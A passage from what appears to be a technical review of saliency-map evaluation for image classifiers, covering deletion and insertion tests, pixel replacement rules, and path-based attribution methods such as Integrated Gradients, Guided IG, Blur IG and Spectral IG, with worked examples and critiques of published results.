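- the picture after scrambling the magnitudes or the phases of its spatial frequencies.

Under deletion, the ranking of the methods changed greatly from rule to rule, so someone who wanted a particular method to rank first could look for a rule that favours it. The ranking was much more stable under insertion, which seems like a reason to prefer insertion.

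Picard and colleagues argue that it isn't. They measured how unfamiliar each altered picture was to the network by comparing the network's internal response to it with the response to the most similar training picture. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from steps at which the picture was out-of-distribution. The test begins with a picture made entirely of replacement pixels, so the maps that score well are those that bring the picture back into distribution in the fewest steps. A method may do this consistently, but that is little evidence of which pixels mattered in the original photograph.

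For deletion, 80% of the score came from steps when the image was still close to the training data. This is partly because the output is highest at the start, when the image is almost intact. Picard and colleagues think deletion could be reliable if pixels were replaced in a way that removed information precisely enough.

The stability of insertion may not extend to other networks. On a vision transformer, with nine replacement rules and 6,000 maps, insertion depended more on the rule than it had on the ResNet50, and deletion was as unreliable as before. Blücher and others proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to get a more stable measure, but in Picard and colleagues' tests with ten rules and 12 methods, the combined score still depended on the rule.

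### Two pixels and a linear model

Even in a linear model, a pixel's measured importance can depend on what replaces it. For example, the model $F(x) = 3x_1 + x_2$ outputs 1.6 for the input $(0.2,\, 1)$. Setting the first pixel to zero changes the output by 0.6, and setting the second to zero changes it by 1.0, so the second pixel looks more important. Adding random noise with a mean of 0.5 changes the output on average by $3 \times 0.5 = 1.5$ for the first pixel and by 0.5 for the second, so the first looks more important.

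A linear model responds to a change in the same way everywhere, so whether the perturbed images are unfamiliar doesn't matter here. The two rules differ because zeroing a pixel measures $w_i x_i$, the weight times the pixel value, while adding noise measures only the weight $w_i$. The first is also what IG gives with a black baseline, and the second is the gradient map.

Picard and colleagues turn this contrast into two propositions about linear models with any number of pixels. The first says that if the replacement is zero, the methods with the lowest deletion score are those that rank pixels by $w_i x_i$. Besides IG, these include gradient times input, RISE, and occlusion, which covers one part of the picture at a time. This is correct. Adding up the outputs over all $d$ steps gives

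$$\mathrm{Del} = d\,F(x) - \sum_{j=1}^{d} (d - j + 1)\, w_{u_j} x_{u_j}.$$

The first pixel removed has the largest multiplier, $d$, because it stays missing for all $d$ steps. The score is therefore lowest when the pixel with the largest $w_i x_i$ is removed first. The published proof leaves out the minus sign but reaches the right conclusion.

The second proposition says that if the test adds noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the gradient map and SmoothGrad have the lowest deletion score. As written, this is the wrong way round. Such noise has a mean of 0.5, so it raises the output of any pixel with a positive weight:

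$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Del}] = d\,F(x) + \tfrac12 \sum_{j=1}^{d} (d - j + 1)\, w_{u_j}.$$

This is lowest when the pixel with the smallest weight is replaced first, and ranking by the gradient gives the highest score. The table shows this calculation for the two-pixel model. Its last row covers a case the propositions omit, where noise replaces the pixel value.

| Replacement rule | Change, pixel 1 | Change, pixel 2 | Deletion score, pixel 1 first | Deletion score, pixel 2 first |
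|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to 0 | −0.6 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Add noise, mean 0.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Add noise, mean −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Fill with noise, mean 0.5 | +0.9 | −0.5 | 4.5 | 3.1 |

The proposition holds if the noise has a negative mean, as in the third row, or if the test measures the size of the change but not its direction. Neither fix matches the experiments, which replace pixels with noise instead of adding noise to them.

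The ranking that gets the lowest deletion score depends on the value used to fill the pixels. In a linear model, filling pixel $i$ with a value that averages $c$ changes the output by $w_i(c - x_i)$ on average, so ranking pixels from highest to lowest $w_i(x_i - c)$ gives the lowest score. Take the input $(0.4,\, 0.9)$ with weights $(3,\, 1)$. Filling with zero lowers the output by 1.2 for the first pixel and by 0.9 for the second, so the first should be removed first. Filling with 0.5 raises the output by 0.3 for the first pixel and lowers it by 0.4 for the second, so the second should be removed first.

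For a linear model, $w_i(x_i - c)$ is also the IG attribution with baseline $c$. A deletion test therefore favours IG with a baseline that matches the test's fill colour, such as grey or black. This fits the earlier finding of Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee that a blurred baseline did well when the test removed pixels by blurring.

### A replacement image computed from the network

Deep networks have both problems, the arbitrary reference value and the unfamiliar picture. Picard and colleagues want a replacement to remove information while keeping the picture close to the training data. They measured removal by how far the network's raw scores fell as they replaced more of the picture, and closeness by the same comparison with training pictures as before. None of the usual rules did well on both measures, and the rules that removed more information made the pictures more unfamiliar.

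They also gave a ResNet50 pictures made entirely of replacement pixels. For most of the replacement rules, the network confidently predicted a class, so these replacements were not neutral inputs. This agrees with what Jain and colleagues found for partly blackened photographs.

Their solution is to compute an image to which the network responds with nothing. The search keeps the strength of each spatial frequency at its average over the dataset, so that the image has some of the statistics of a photograph, and adjusts only the phases $\varphi$, which determine where the patterns lie:

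$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi}\; \big\lVert f_\ell\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\big) \big\rVert^2.$$

Here $r$ contains the fixed strengths, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the inverse Fourier transform, which turns frequencies into an image, and $f_\ell$ is the network's response just before its last layer. If that response is zero, the class scores equal the last layer's bias terms. The search runs once per network, and the resulting image can supply replacement pixels for any photograph. The images for nine networks looked very different, which supports the view that no single image is empty for every network.

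According to Picard and colleagues, this image removes information more efficiently than the existing rules while staying closer to the training data. The improvement seems real on their two measures, but the measures are biased towards it. The search pushes the network's internal response to zero, and closeness to the training data is measured as a distance between internal responses. As they note, a picture with a response of exactly zero can be no farther from the training data than it is from the training picture with the weakest response. A good score therefore partly follows from how the image is made, and it doesn't guarantee that a photograph with a piece of this image pasted into it is a natural input for the network.

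The search may also stop at an image that is not the best one, and a different starting point could lead to a different image. More importantly, a better trade-off does not guarantee a correct ranking of saliency methods. Testing the ranking would require a network for which the important pixels are already known.

### Restoring sharpness to a blurred image

Information curves are a variant of the insertion test designed to avoid flat colours. Kapishnikov and colleagues start with a blurred copy of the photograph and restore the original pixels in the order the map ranks them, so the pictures have a sharp region on a blurred background. They plot the network's performance against the amount of information in the picture instead of the number of restored pixels. With a pixel count, a detailed area and an equally large patch of plain sky would count the same, although restoring the detailed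 area adds more information.

A program estimates the information in the partly sharpened picture by comparing its compressed file size with that of the original. For example, *IDGI* (2023), which presents a later method for cleaning up IG maps, makes 25 partly sharpened copies of each photograph and sorts them into 100 bins by information level. The accuracy information curve shows the share of correct predictions in each bin. The softmax information curve shows the median ratio of the class probability for the partly sharpened picture to that for the original (*Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, 2023). A larger area under either curve is better.

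Blur causes less missingness bias than a flat colour, which is a point in favour of these curves, but it does not solve the problem. A light blur leaves much of the information in place, while a strong one produces images that *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models* (2021) describes as "significantly out of distribution". Choosing the width of the blur therefore involves the same trade-off between removing information and keeping the image familiar.

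### Filling the hole with a generated picture

Generative inpainting appears to avoid the trade-off. An image generator fills the removed region with content that suits its surroundings, so the object disappears and the picture still looks like a photograph. Medicine has a clear demand for this. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, warn that covering part of a tissue slide with a solid colour creates something that isn't tissue and distorts the attributions.

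Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, tried inpainting on a network that detects harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay, Alaska. They trained the detector on 1,897 images. Of 76 test images, 44 contained a seal that it detected with a confidence of at least 0.40. A segmentation model outlined the seals, and the image generator Stable Diffusion replaced them with ice or water. In 36 of the 44 images (82%), the detector then found no seal. Average confidence across all 44 fell from 0.696 to 0.108.

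They conclude that the detector relies on the shape of the seal and not on its surroundings. A second experiment supports this: they cut out the seals and placed them on 15 generated backgrounds, from forests to offices, which made 660 pictures. The detector missed the seals in only 42 of these (6.4%), although it missed them in 31.8% of the beach pictures. In some pictures it also labelled clouds or studio equipment as seals.

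The eight images in which a detection remained are harder to interpret. The report gives their average confidence as 0.108, which cannot be right because a detection counts only if its confidence is at least 0.40. The figure is consistent with an average over all 44 images, counting the other 36 as zero, which would put the average for the eight at about 0.59. The detector may have been responding to the surroundings after all, or the generator may have painted something that looked like a seal, but the detector's output doesn't show which.

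A third experiment has the same difficulty. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues used the generator to replace the seals with boats. It produced a plausible boat in only 20 of the 44 images, and in ten of these the detector still reported a seal. They infer that the detector confuses the textures and outlines of boats with those of seals. But the generator had to fit each boat into a seal-shaped hole, which may have made the boats look unusually like seals. In one case, two similar-looking fills gave opposite results, with no detection for one and a confidence of 0.45 for the other. The researchers acknowledge that the generator has its own biases and that its settings affect the outcome. They also judged the realism of the fills by eye, so it is unclear how closely the pictures resembled the detector's training images.

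Picard and colleagues' more basic objection is that the generator can restore the evidence the test removed. In a well-known example, a classifier recognises huskies by the snow in the background. A good map ranks the snow highest, so the deletion test removes the snow first. The generator fills the gap to match what is left, a husky in a snowy landscape, so it paints snow. The classifier's output hardly changes, and the correct map gets a bad score. If the test removes the dog instead, the generator may paint snow there too, which adds evidence for "husky". Picard and colleagues also show two very different masks, one of scattered pixels and one more structured, from which a generator rebuilt nearly the same picture, so both would get similar deletion scores.

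This objection is decisive against inpainting as a general way to score saliency maps, because information that a generator can infer from the rest of the picture is still in the picture after the pixels are replaced. It matters less in the seal study, where the researchers chose a whole object to remove and wanted to know what the detector does without it. Even there, the researchers need to look at each generated picture before drawing a conclusion about the detector.

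## The straight line from black to picture

IG also runs the network on altered pictures, but it leaves no holes in them. At each step on the line from a black baseline, it dims every pixel by the same fraction, so a bird's outline and the fine detail of its feathers appear at the same rate. Kim and colleagues see this as a weakness, because networks can react erratically to fine detail and IG adds those reactions to the map from the first steps onward.

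The early pictures on the line are very dark. With 50 steps, the brightest pixel in the first picture has a value of about 5 out of 255, and a person would see only black. IG gives the gradient at this picture the same weight as the gradient at the photograph itself.

Sarpong and Commey consider these early pictures out-of-distribution. For two features, they sketch an alternative path that starts from a blurred baseline and stays among inputs resembling the training data. Their survey sorts attribution methods by five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, the baseline, the path, the perturbations, and the quantity the method conserves. The path matters even when the baseline stays the same.

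### One baseline, three answers

For the product $x_1 x_2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, the straight line gives attributions of $(0.5,\, 0.5)$. If the path instead changes one feature completely before the other, the second feature gets all the attribution, so the result is $(0, 1)$ or $(1, 0)$.

Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, describe what a change of path can do in general. With both ends fixed, it can only move credit from some features to others. If the output is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, it can't do even that, so only interactions between features make the path matter. For two features, Green's theorem gives the amount. If one path runs below another in the unit square, the first feature gets less credit on the lower path, and the difference is

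$$\iint \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_1\,\partial x_2}\,dx_1\,dx_2$$

over the area between the paths. For the product, the mixed derivative is 1 and the difference is simply that area. Deep networks combine pixels in far more complicated ways, which leaves a lot of room for the path to affect the map. Sarpong and Commey don't count this as an error. In their view the division of credit stays open until someone adds assumptions, and choosing a path is one such assumption.

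### How noise builds up along the line

IG maps often have specks of high attribution scattered over the background. Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, trace some of these specks to the straight line. For one photograph, they plotted, along the line from black, the rate at which the output changes, $\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\partial F/\partial x_i$, and the length of the gradient vector. The rate was close to zero from $\alpha = 0.3$ to $\alpha = 1$, so almost all of the change in output came in the first third of the line. The gradient stayed large after that.

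If the gradient is large but the output does not change along the line, the gradient points away from the line. Pictures just off the line would get much higher or lower scores. At each step, the pixels' positive and negative contributions cancel in the total, but an individual pixel's contribution is not zero and stays in the map unless later steps cancel it. Most of this noise would average out if the gradients at different steps were unrelated. Kapishnikov and colleagues compared the gradients at three points on the line with those at all other points and found that they were correlated, so the same pixels keep receiving contributions of the same sign.

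A three-pixel function shows why completeness doesn't prevent this:

$$F(x_1, x_2, x_3) = x_3 + 4\,(x_1 - x_2)(1 - x_3).$$

The output is 0 for the black picture $(0,0,0)$ and 1 for the white picture $(1,1,1)$. In the white picture only the third pixel matters, because the factor $1 - x_3$ is zero, so the output stays 1 if the first pixel, the second or both are turned black. But on the straight line, the derivatives for the first two pixels are $4(1-\alpha)$ and $-4(1-\alpha)$, which average 2 and −2, so IG gives $(2, -2, 1)$. These attributions add up to 1, as they should, but they would also do so if the coefficient were 400 instead of 4. Taking more steps would not change them, because they are the exact integrals.

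### Guided IG

Kapishnikov and colleagues propose choosing the path with the help of the network's own gradients. Ideally, the path would minimise the sum of the absolute contributions,

$$\ell_{\text{noise}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \int_0^1 \left|\frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\,\gamma_i'(\alpha)\right| d\alpha.$$

Finding that path would require knowing the network's output everywhere, so Guided IG uses a greedy rule:

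1. Compute the gradient at the current picture, starting with the baseline.
2. Among the pixels that have not reached their final values, select the 10% with the smallest absolute derivatives.
3. Move these pixels towards their final values and leave all others alone. With $T$ steps in total, stop when the summed distance to the photograph has shrunk by $1/T$ of its original size. If the selected pixels arrive too early, select the next 10% and continue with the same gradient.
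4. Add to each moved pixel's attribution the distance it moved times its derivative.
5. Repeat from the new picture until every pixel has arrived.

In the three-pixel example, the derivatives at the start are 4, −4 and 1, so the third pixel moves first. As it brightens, the other two derivatives shrink in absolute value, reaching 1 and −1 at $x_3 = 0.75$. The first two pixels then move to their final values, and the third moves the rest of the way after them. If the steps are very small and only the pixels with the smallest absolute derivative move at any time, the result is $(1, -1, 1)$, with half of the noise removed.

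A path built this way can stray far from the straight line. By the bound in the paper, it can be up to $\sqrt{n}$ times as long, which is 388 times for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. Kapishnikov and colleagues therefore add anchors, which are evenly spaced points on the straight line that the path must pass through. The algorithm runs separately between each pair of neighbouring anchors. With very many anchors, the path is practically the straight line.

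Guided IG needs the same order of computation as IG, but it takes longer on hardware that does many calculations in parallel. IG's intermediate pictures are known from the start, so a program can compute their gradients at the same time. In Guided IG, each picture depends on the gradient at the previous one, so only separate photographs can be processed in parallel. Anchors should allow more parallel computation, since every segment starts from a known picture.

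### Which axioms survive

Guided IG is a path method, so it satisfies completeness and gives zero attribution to features the function doesn't use. It satisfies implementation invariance because it uses only the function's gradients. Kapishnikov and colleagues also prove that it satisfies symmetry. Two interchangeable pixels with the same start and end values have equal derivatives as long as their values are equal, so the rule always moves both or neither. This is consistent with the earlier arguments for the straight line, because those arguments are about a single path that works for every function, and Guided IG picks a new path for each function. Sarpong and Commey say the method loses symmetry, but they describe the rule backwards, with the steepest pixels moving first.

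Their table also lists Guided IG as satisfying linearity, but it does not. With a black baseline and input $(1,1)$, the attributions for $x_1 x_2$ are $(0.5,\, 0.5)$ by symmetry, and those for $0.1\,x_1$ are $(0.1,\, 0)$ on every path. Linearity would therefore require $(0.6,\, 0.5)$ for the sum of the two functions. But the sum has derivatives 0.1 and 0 at the start, so the second pixel moves first and gets 0, and the first pixel then gets 1.1. Adding the small term $0.1\,x_1$ has thus moved all of the second pixel's credit to the first. With 20 anchors the result is about $(0.62,\, 0.48)$, so anchors largely fix the problem in this case by bringing the method closer to IG.

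Guided IG's rule also compares derivatives between pixels, and derivatives depend on units. Scaling the colour channels by different amounts can change the order in which the path changes them. The method therefore lacks the independence from units that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn used to justify the straight line.

It also doesn't help with dark objects. Kavak and Wachinger point out that each pixel's value stays between its baseline and final values, so a pixel for which the two are equal never changes. The black beetle is therefore still missing from the map when the baseline is black.

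### Results on photographs and retinas

Kapishnikov and colleagues first tested the method on closed paths, which lead from a photograph through two random points and back. Every path has a reverse that cancels it, so they argue that each pixel's true attribution is zero. Over 10,000 such paths on ImageNet photographs, Guided IG's mean squared error was 3.6 to 5.2 times smaller than IG's, depending on the network. But the test favours any method that gives small attributions, and the greedy rule is designed to produce them.

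They then measured how well the maps picked out objects that people had marked. The score is the area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. They used about 4,000 ImageNet photographs per network, 5,000 photographs from Open Images (another public collection), and 165 retina images for a network that detects diabetic eye disease. The path methods used 200 steps and a black baseline. Grad-CAM, included for comparison, makes a coarse map from the last convolutional layer.

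| Method | ImageNet, MobileNet | ImageNet, Inception | ImageNet, ResNet | Open Images | Retinas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.611 | 0.610 | 0.611 | 0.606 | 0.643 |
| IG | 0.629 | 0.655 | 0.669 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
| Guided IG, no anchors | 0.705 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.691 | 0.696 | 0.706 | 0.624 | 0.863 |
| IG with SmoothGrad | 0.742 | 0.773 | 0.781 | 0.662 | 0.637 |
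| Grad-CAM | 0.776 | 0.761 | 0.755 | 0.474 | 0.837 |

Guided IG clearly improves on IG for photographs. On the retina images, the free path did worse than an edge detector, and Guided IG beat IG only with the anchors. Averaging IG over noisy copies of the picture beat Guided IG on all the photographs, so averaging removes this noise more effectively than a better path does, at least by this measure.

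Agreement with human annotations doesn't show what the network used. The softmax information curve instead tracks the network's output as a blurred picture regains its sharpness. On Open Images, IG scored 0.694 on this measure, while Guided IG scored 0.634 without anchors, 0.701 with 20 and 0.734 with 40. The ImageNet gains were small without anchors and somewhat larger with them. Kapishnikov and colleagues suggest 20 anchors as a reasonable default.

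Some of the advantage also depends on the black baseline. On Open Images, the free path beat IG by 0.073 in agreement with annotators when both started from black, but by only 0.007 (0.607 versus 0.600) when both averaged over two random baselines. On the retina images, the lead of the version with 20 anchors shrank from 0.030 to 0.001.

### Quieter gradients, stranger pictures

The greedy rule has no way to tell noise from real evidence against a class. Consider

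$$F(x_1, x_2) = x_1(1 - x_2),$$

where the first pixel speaks for the class and the second cancels it. At the input $(1,1)$ the output is 0, but blackening the second pixel raises it to 1, so this pixel clearly matters. From a black baseline, IG gives $(0.5,\, -0.5)$. In Guided IG the second pixel moves first, because its derivative is 0, and it gets nothing. The derivative for the first pixel has then fallen to 0 as well, and the map is blank. Both maps satisfy completeness. By the measure $\ell_{\text{noise}}$ the blank one is perfect.

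The pictures on the guided path also look unnatural. The midpoint of the straight line resembles an underexposed photograph, while halfway along the free guided path some pixels have their final colours and others beside them are still black. Such pictures resemble the partly erased ones in deletion and insertion tests. Jain, Salman and colleagues found that ResNet-50 misclassified photographs with blackened patches as crossword puzzles.

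Sarpong and Commey make the same point with an example of two features that are equal in all the training data, so the inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are out-of-distribution. The straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ keeps the features equal, while a path that fully changes one feature before the other passes through one of those inputs. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar too, and uniform dimming preserves this similarity better than changing pixels in order of their gradients.

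Kapishnikov and colleagues say that one reason to stay near the line is the risk of out-of-distribution pictures. They didn't measure how unfamiliar the pictures on either path were to the network, so it is unclear whether unfamiliar pictures explain the poor retina results without anchors.

### Values between absence and presence

Akhtar and Jalwana (2023), in *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution*, object that Guided IG changed the path instead of addressing the features on it. In the game theory behind path methods, a path leads from a player's absence to its presence. Absence has no unambiguous definition for pixels, so the baseline is ill-defined and the values along the path need not lie between a pixel's absence and its presence.

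They illustrate a related problem with a function that follows one rule for dark inputs and another for bright ones. It equals $x_1 + 4x_2 + 1$ when neither feature exceeds 1, and $4x_1 + x_2 + 2$ when both do. The second rule applies at both $(1.5,\, 1.5)$ and $(4, 4)$, so the first feature has four times the weight of the second. IG from $(0,0)$ gives $(3,\, 4.5)$ at the first input and $(13,\, 7)$ at the second. Two thirds of the line to the first input lies where the dark rule applies, so IG ranks the second feature higher there. (The paper prints other numbers, which don't follow from the function, but they show the same reversal.)

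Akhtar and Jalwana propose using a baseline to which the model applies the same linear rule as to the input. Every attribution is then the derivative at the input times the distance from the baseline, which gives consistent rankings. But the path then adds nothing, and the saturation problem returns. In practice, they start from a blurred copy of the photograph and search for a picture with nearly the same raw scores as the original, while keeping every pixel at least a set distance from its original value.

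They also filter the gradients along the line. A pixel's derivative, multiplied by its remaining distance to the input, counts only if it has the same sign as the derivative at the input and is smaller in magnitude. For the saturated network $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ at $x = 2$, the derivative at the input is 0 and no value can be smaller in magnitude, so the filter rejects every gradient on the line, including the nonzero ones that IG was designed to collect.

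The method still scored well on 2,500 ImageNet photographs. On ResNet-50, its insertion score minus its deletion score was 0.531, compared with 0.371 for IG. Most of the gain came from the new baseline, since the filter with a black baseline scored 0.381.

### Straight lines from random noise

Kavak and Wachinger compared 15 attribution methods on three image collections and two networks, using nine measures. The methods included IG and Guided IG with black baselines, and straight-line IG with baselines of Gaussian noise clipped to the valid pixel range. The table gives averages for five of the measures. Faithfulness correlation compares the summed attributions of random groups of pixels with the drop in output when those pixels are replaced. The pointing game counts how often the highest-ranked pixel lies on the object. Class similarity compares the maps for two different classes of the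 same picture, and lower is better because the maps should differ.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion | Faithfulness correlation | Pointing game | Class similarity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, black | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.024 | 0.709 | 0.612 |
| Guided IG, black | 0.227 | 0.261 | 0.062 | 0.820 | 0.612 |
| IG, one noise baseline | 0.127 | 0.347 | 0.074 | 0.806 | 0.527 |
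| IG, 16 noise baselines | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.207 | 0.851 | 0.400 |

Guided IG beat ordinary IG on seven of the nine measures, but not on insertion. A straight line from a single noise image beat Guided IG on five of the nine with the same nominal number of steps. Averaging over 16 noise images beat Guided IG on eight, but took 16 times as much computation. Similarly, Kim and colleagues found that a mean-colour baseline improved IG's score more than switching to Guided IG did.

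Kavak and Wachinger also compared two ways of using the larger budget. They averaged over either 16 straight lines from different noise images or 16 paths from a single noise image, with the pixels changing at random rates along each path. The straight lines had the better average on all nine measures, so varying the baseline helped more than varying the path for these networks.

The deletion and insertion scores probably exaggerate the advantage of noise. Both tests fill removed pixels with the average colour of the training images, which for ImageNet is close to mid-grey, and the noise baselines also average to mid-grey. As in the linear model, a deletion test favours a baseline that matches its fill colour. In the pointing game, which replaces no pixels, the single noise baseline scored slightly below Guided IG, but the average over 16 noise baselines still scored above it.

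The lines that score best on these measures start from random noise and pass through grainy mixtures of noise and photograph. These mixtures are no more natural than the images on the other lines, and they are hardly typical training images. Better scores are therefore not evidence that the network received more familiar images.

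## Paths that blur, decompose or follow natural images

The straight-line path from a black baseline brightens all pixels in proportion, and Guided IG changes pixels in an order set by the network's gradients. Neither takes account of what the picture shows. Several research groups have designed paths that do, by gradually sharpening a blurred copy of the picture, by adding its broad structure before its detail, or by passing only through images that look like photographs.

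### Sharpening a blurred picture

Blur IG, which Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020) introduced in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, replaces dimming with blur. The brightness of pixel $p$ in the blurred picture is a weighted average of its surroundings,

$$L_p(\alpha) = \sum_q \frac{1}{\pi\alpha}\, e^{-\lVert q\rVert^2/\alpha}\; x_{p-q},$$

where $q$ runs over the offsets to other pixels and $\alpha$ sets the width of the blur. The photograph itself is the case $\alpha = 0$. The whole family of pictures, from sharp to featureless, is the photograph's Gaussian scale space. Blur IG runs through it from the blurred end and sums gradients on the way:

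$$\mathrm{BlurIG}_p = \int_{\infty}^{0} \frac{\partial F(L(\alpha))}{\partial L_p}\,\frac{\partial L_p}{\partial \alpha}\, d\alpha.$$

A pixel gets credit when its brightness changes at a level of blur where the network responds to that change.

Xu and colleagues chose Gaussian blur because they wanted a perturbation that only destroys information. If a perturbation adds a feature, the score may change because the network has detected something that was never in the photograph. Their argument uses the fact that blur spreads brightness as heat spreads through a metal plate:

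$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\alpha} = \tfrac14 \nabla^2 L.$$

The Laplacian $\nabla^2 L$ compares a pixel with its surroundings. At a bright peak the surroundings are darker, so the Laplacian is negative or zero and more blur can't make the peak brighter. Similarly, blur can't make a dark dip darker. This property is called causality, and a theorem from the 1990s shows that the Gaussian is the only smooth filter that has it while treating all directions and all scales alike. Dimming towards black violates causality because it makes dark dips darker. A noise baseline is worse because it creates new peaks, and Xu and colleagues blame these for stray spots in IG's map of a starfish.

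Causality is a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because blur can still create new peaks in brightness. For example, if brightness is plotted as height, an image might have two broad hills joined by a thin ridge that slopes steadily down from the higher top to the lower one. The lower top is not a peak, since the ridge leads upwards from it. Blur flattens the thin ridge first, and the lower top becomes a peak. More importantly, causality concerns brightness and not the network's classes, so blur can remove detail from an input and still add evidence for another class. When Xu and colleagues blurred images of lemons, the network often classified them as ping-pong balls. As they blurred a violin recording further, the network classified it as a synthesiser, then a singing bowl, then a sine wave.

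### Whether the blur path has a baseline

Blur IG still seems to have a baseline, although Xu and colleagues present it as removing that parameter. Completeness means that a path method always compares the photograph with a starting image. Blur IG starts from the most blurred copy, which Sarpong and Commey list as its baseline. Xu and colleagues also require the maximum blur to leave an image without information, which is much the same as what Sundararajan, Taly and Yan asked of a baseline.

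With unlimited blur, the path starts from a plain image in the photograph's average colour if the program mirrors the photograph at its edges, or from a black image if it treats everything outside the frame as black. In practice the blur must be limited, and Kim and colleagues ran Blur IG with a maximum standard deviation of 35 pixels. In an image 224 pixels wide, a light-to-dark wave as wide as the image then keeps $e^{-2\pi^2\cdot 35^2/224^2} \approx 62\%$ of its contrast, and a wave half as wide keeps 15%. Bright sky above dark ground would still be visible, so a network could still get some information from the starting image.

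With Blur IG, the user chooses a filter, a way to handle the edges and a maximum blur width instead of a colour. One advantage is that Blur IG gives the same map for the two equivalent MNIST networks of Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, even if the user doesn't know which number means black. This is because, with mirrored edges, adding a constant to every pixel adds the same constant to every blurred copy. A checkerboard shift would still change the map, because the filter would blur the checkerboard too.

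Black pixels can also receive attribution. For example, a black pixel beside a small white spot is dark grey in the most blurred picture. As the picture sharpens, light concentrates around the spot, so the pixel first brightens and then darkens to black. If the gradient differs between the brightening and the darkening, the two contributions don't cancel.

With these detours, the methods no longer satisfy two axioms. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn showed that a path method can guarantee a helpful feature a non-negative attribution only if no pixel's value reverses direction along the path. Symmetry also fails, because two pixels with equal values at both ends of the path can differ in between if their neighbours differ. Xu and colleagues reply that symmetry ignores where pixels are and suits text better than images, which seems fair. The methods still satisfy completeness, linearity, implementation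 invariance and the rule that unused features get zero attribution, because the path doesn't depend on the network.

### What the network makes of blurred pictures

Xu and colleagues tested whether the blur path is more natural by looking at the network's labels along it. For 50 pictures from each of 100 ImageNet classes, they took the last wrong label before the network settled on the right one and measured the distance between the two labels in WordNet, a tree of concepts in which "Maltese" sits below "dog" and "dog" below "animal". The average distance was 8.59 for Blur IG and 9.17 for IG with a random baseline. The difference was significantly greater than 0.25, but only barely ($t = 1.674$, with a threshold of 1.660). They gave no figure for a black baseline. The test is also weak evidence of how close the pictures are to the training data, since a network can give a sensible label to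 a very strange picture.

Sagemüller and Verdier (2022), in *Ablation Path Saliency*, searched for sequences of masks that replace as much of a photograph as possible while the classifier keeps its prediction. However, they got better results by fading pixels towards the baseline than by progressively blurring them. They suspect that the classifier behaves quite differently on a picture with no fine detail.

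Blur IG agreed with human annotators only slightly better than IG did. On 9,684 ImageNet pictures, the area under the ROC curve was 0.738 for Blur IG, 0.710 for IG with a black baseline and 0.729 for IG with black and white baselines. On 141 retina images, Blur IG scored 0.831 and black-baseline IG 0.828, but IG did better on a second measure. Xu and colleagues also note that Blur IG has its own bias, towards shape. In a photograph of a baboon, it marked the outline of the head and limbs, while IG with a grey copy of the photograph as its baseline marked the pink face.

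Unlike other methods, Blur IG shows the scale at which the network recognises something. Most of the credit for a steel arch bridge arose between blur widths of 6 and 3 pixels, and for a Maltese dog between 3 and 0. This makes sense because telling dog breeds apart takes fine detail. In another case, the network classified a container as "eggnog", and only Blur IG highlighted the packaging label. Xu and colleagues checked the label's importance by showing the network similar containers without it, which the network classified as water jugs.

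### Adding the largest components first

Spectral IG, by Kim and colleagues, also goes from coarse to fine, but it keeps an ordinary baseline and takes the order from the picture itself. It treats each colour channel of the difference $\Delta = x - x'$ as a matrix, with one entry per pixel, and applies a singular value decomposition:

$$\Delta = \sum_{i} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0.$$

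Each component $u_i v_i^\top$ is a column of numbers times a row of numbers, which looks like a plaid pattern, and $\sigma_i$ measures how strong the pattern is. By a classical theorem, the first $k$ components give the best approximation to $\Delta$, in squared error, among all matrices built from $k$ such patterns.

Switching patterns on abruptly would make the integral inaccurate, so Spectral IG fades them in. Component $i$ starts at

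$$s_i = (1-\omega)\left(1 - \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_1}\right)$$

and grows evenly until it reaches full strength at $s_i + \omega$. With the default $\omega = 0.4$, the strongest component grows from $\alpha = 0$ to 0.4, one half as strong from 0.3 to 0.7, and the faintest from 0.6 to 1. At $\omega = 1$ all of them grow together and the method is ordinary IG. The attributions come from the usual sum of gradients times pixel changes.

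A picture of four pixels shows what this does. Let the top row be white and white, the bottom row white and black, and the baseline black. The singular values are 1.618 and 0.618. The first component alone would be

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.17 & 0.72 \\ 0.72 & 0.45 \end{pmatrix},$$

so the black pixel first brightens, to about 0.41, and darkens again when the second component arrives. Take the earlier detector for a black beetle on a pale leaf, $b(1-d)$, with the top left pixel as $b$ and the black one as $d$. IG from black gives the dark pixel nothing, while Spectral IG gives it 0.22 and leaves 0.78 for $b$.

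The same example also shows two drawbacks. The top left pixel reaches 1.16 along the path, which is brighter than white and doesn't occur in any training image. The symmetry axiom also fails. The two pixels of the top row both start black and end white, so if the classifier multiplies them, each should get ½, but they get 0.28 and 0.72. Kim and colleagues prove a different symmetry property, that rotating or mirroring a picture rotates or mirrors its map if the classifier ignores such changes. The other axioms hold as they do for Blur IG.

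Kim and colleagues compared ten methods on ImageNet and two smaller photo collections, one of pet breeds and one of flowers. The table gives the insertion score minus the deletion score on ImageNet.

| Method | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 |
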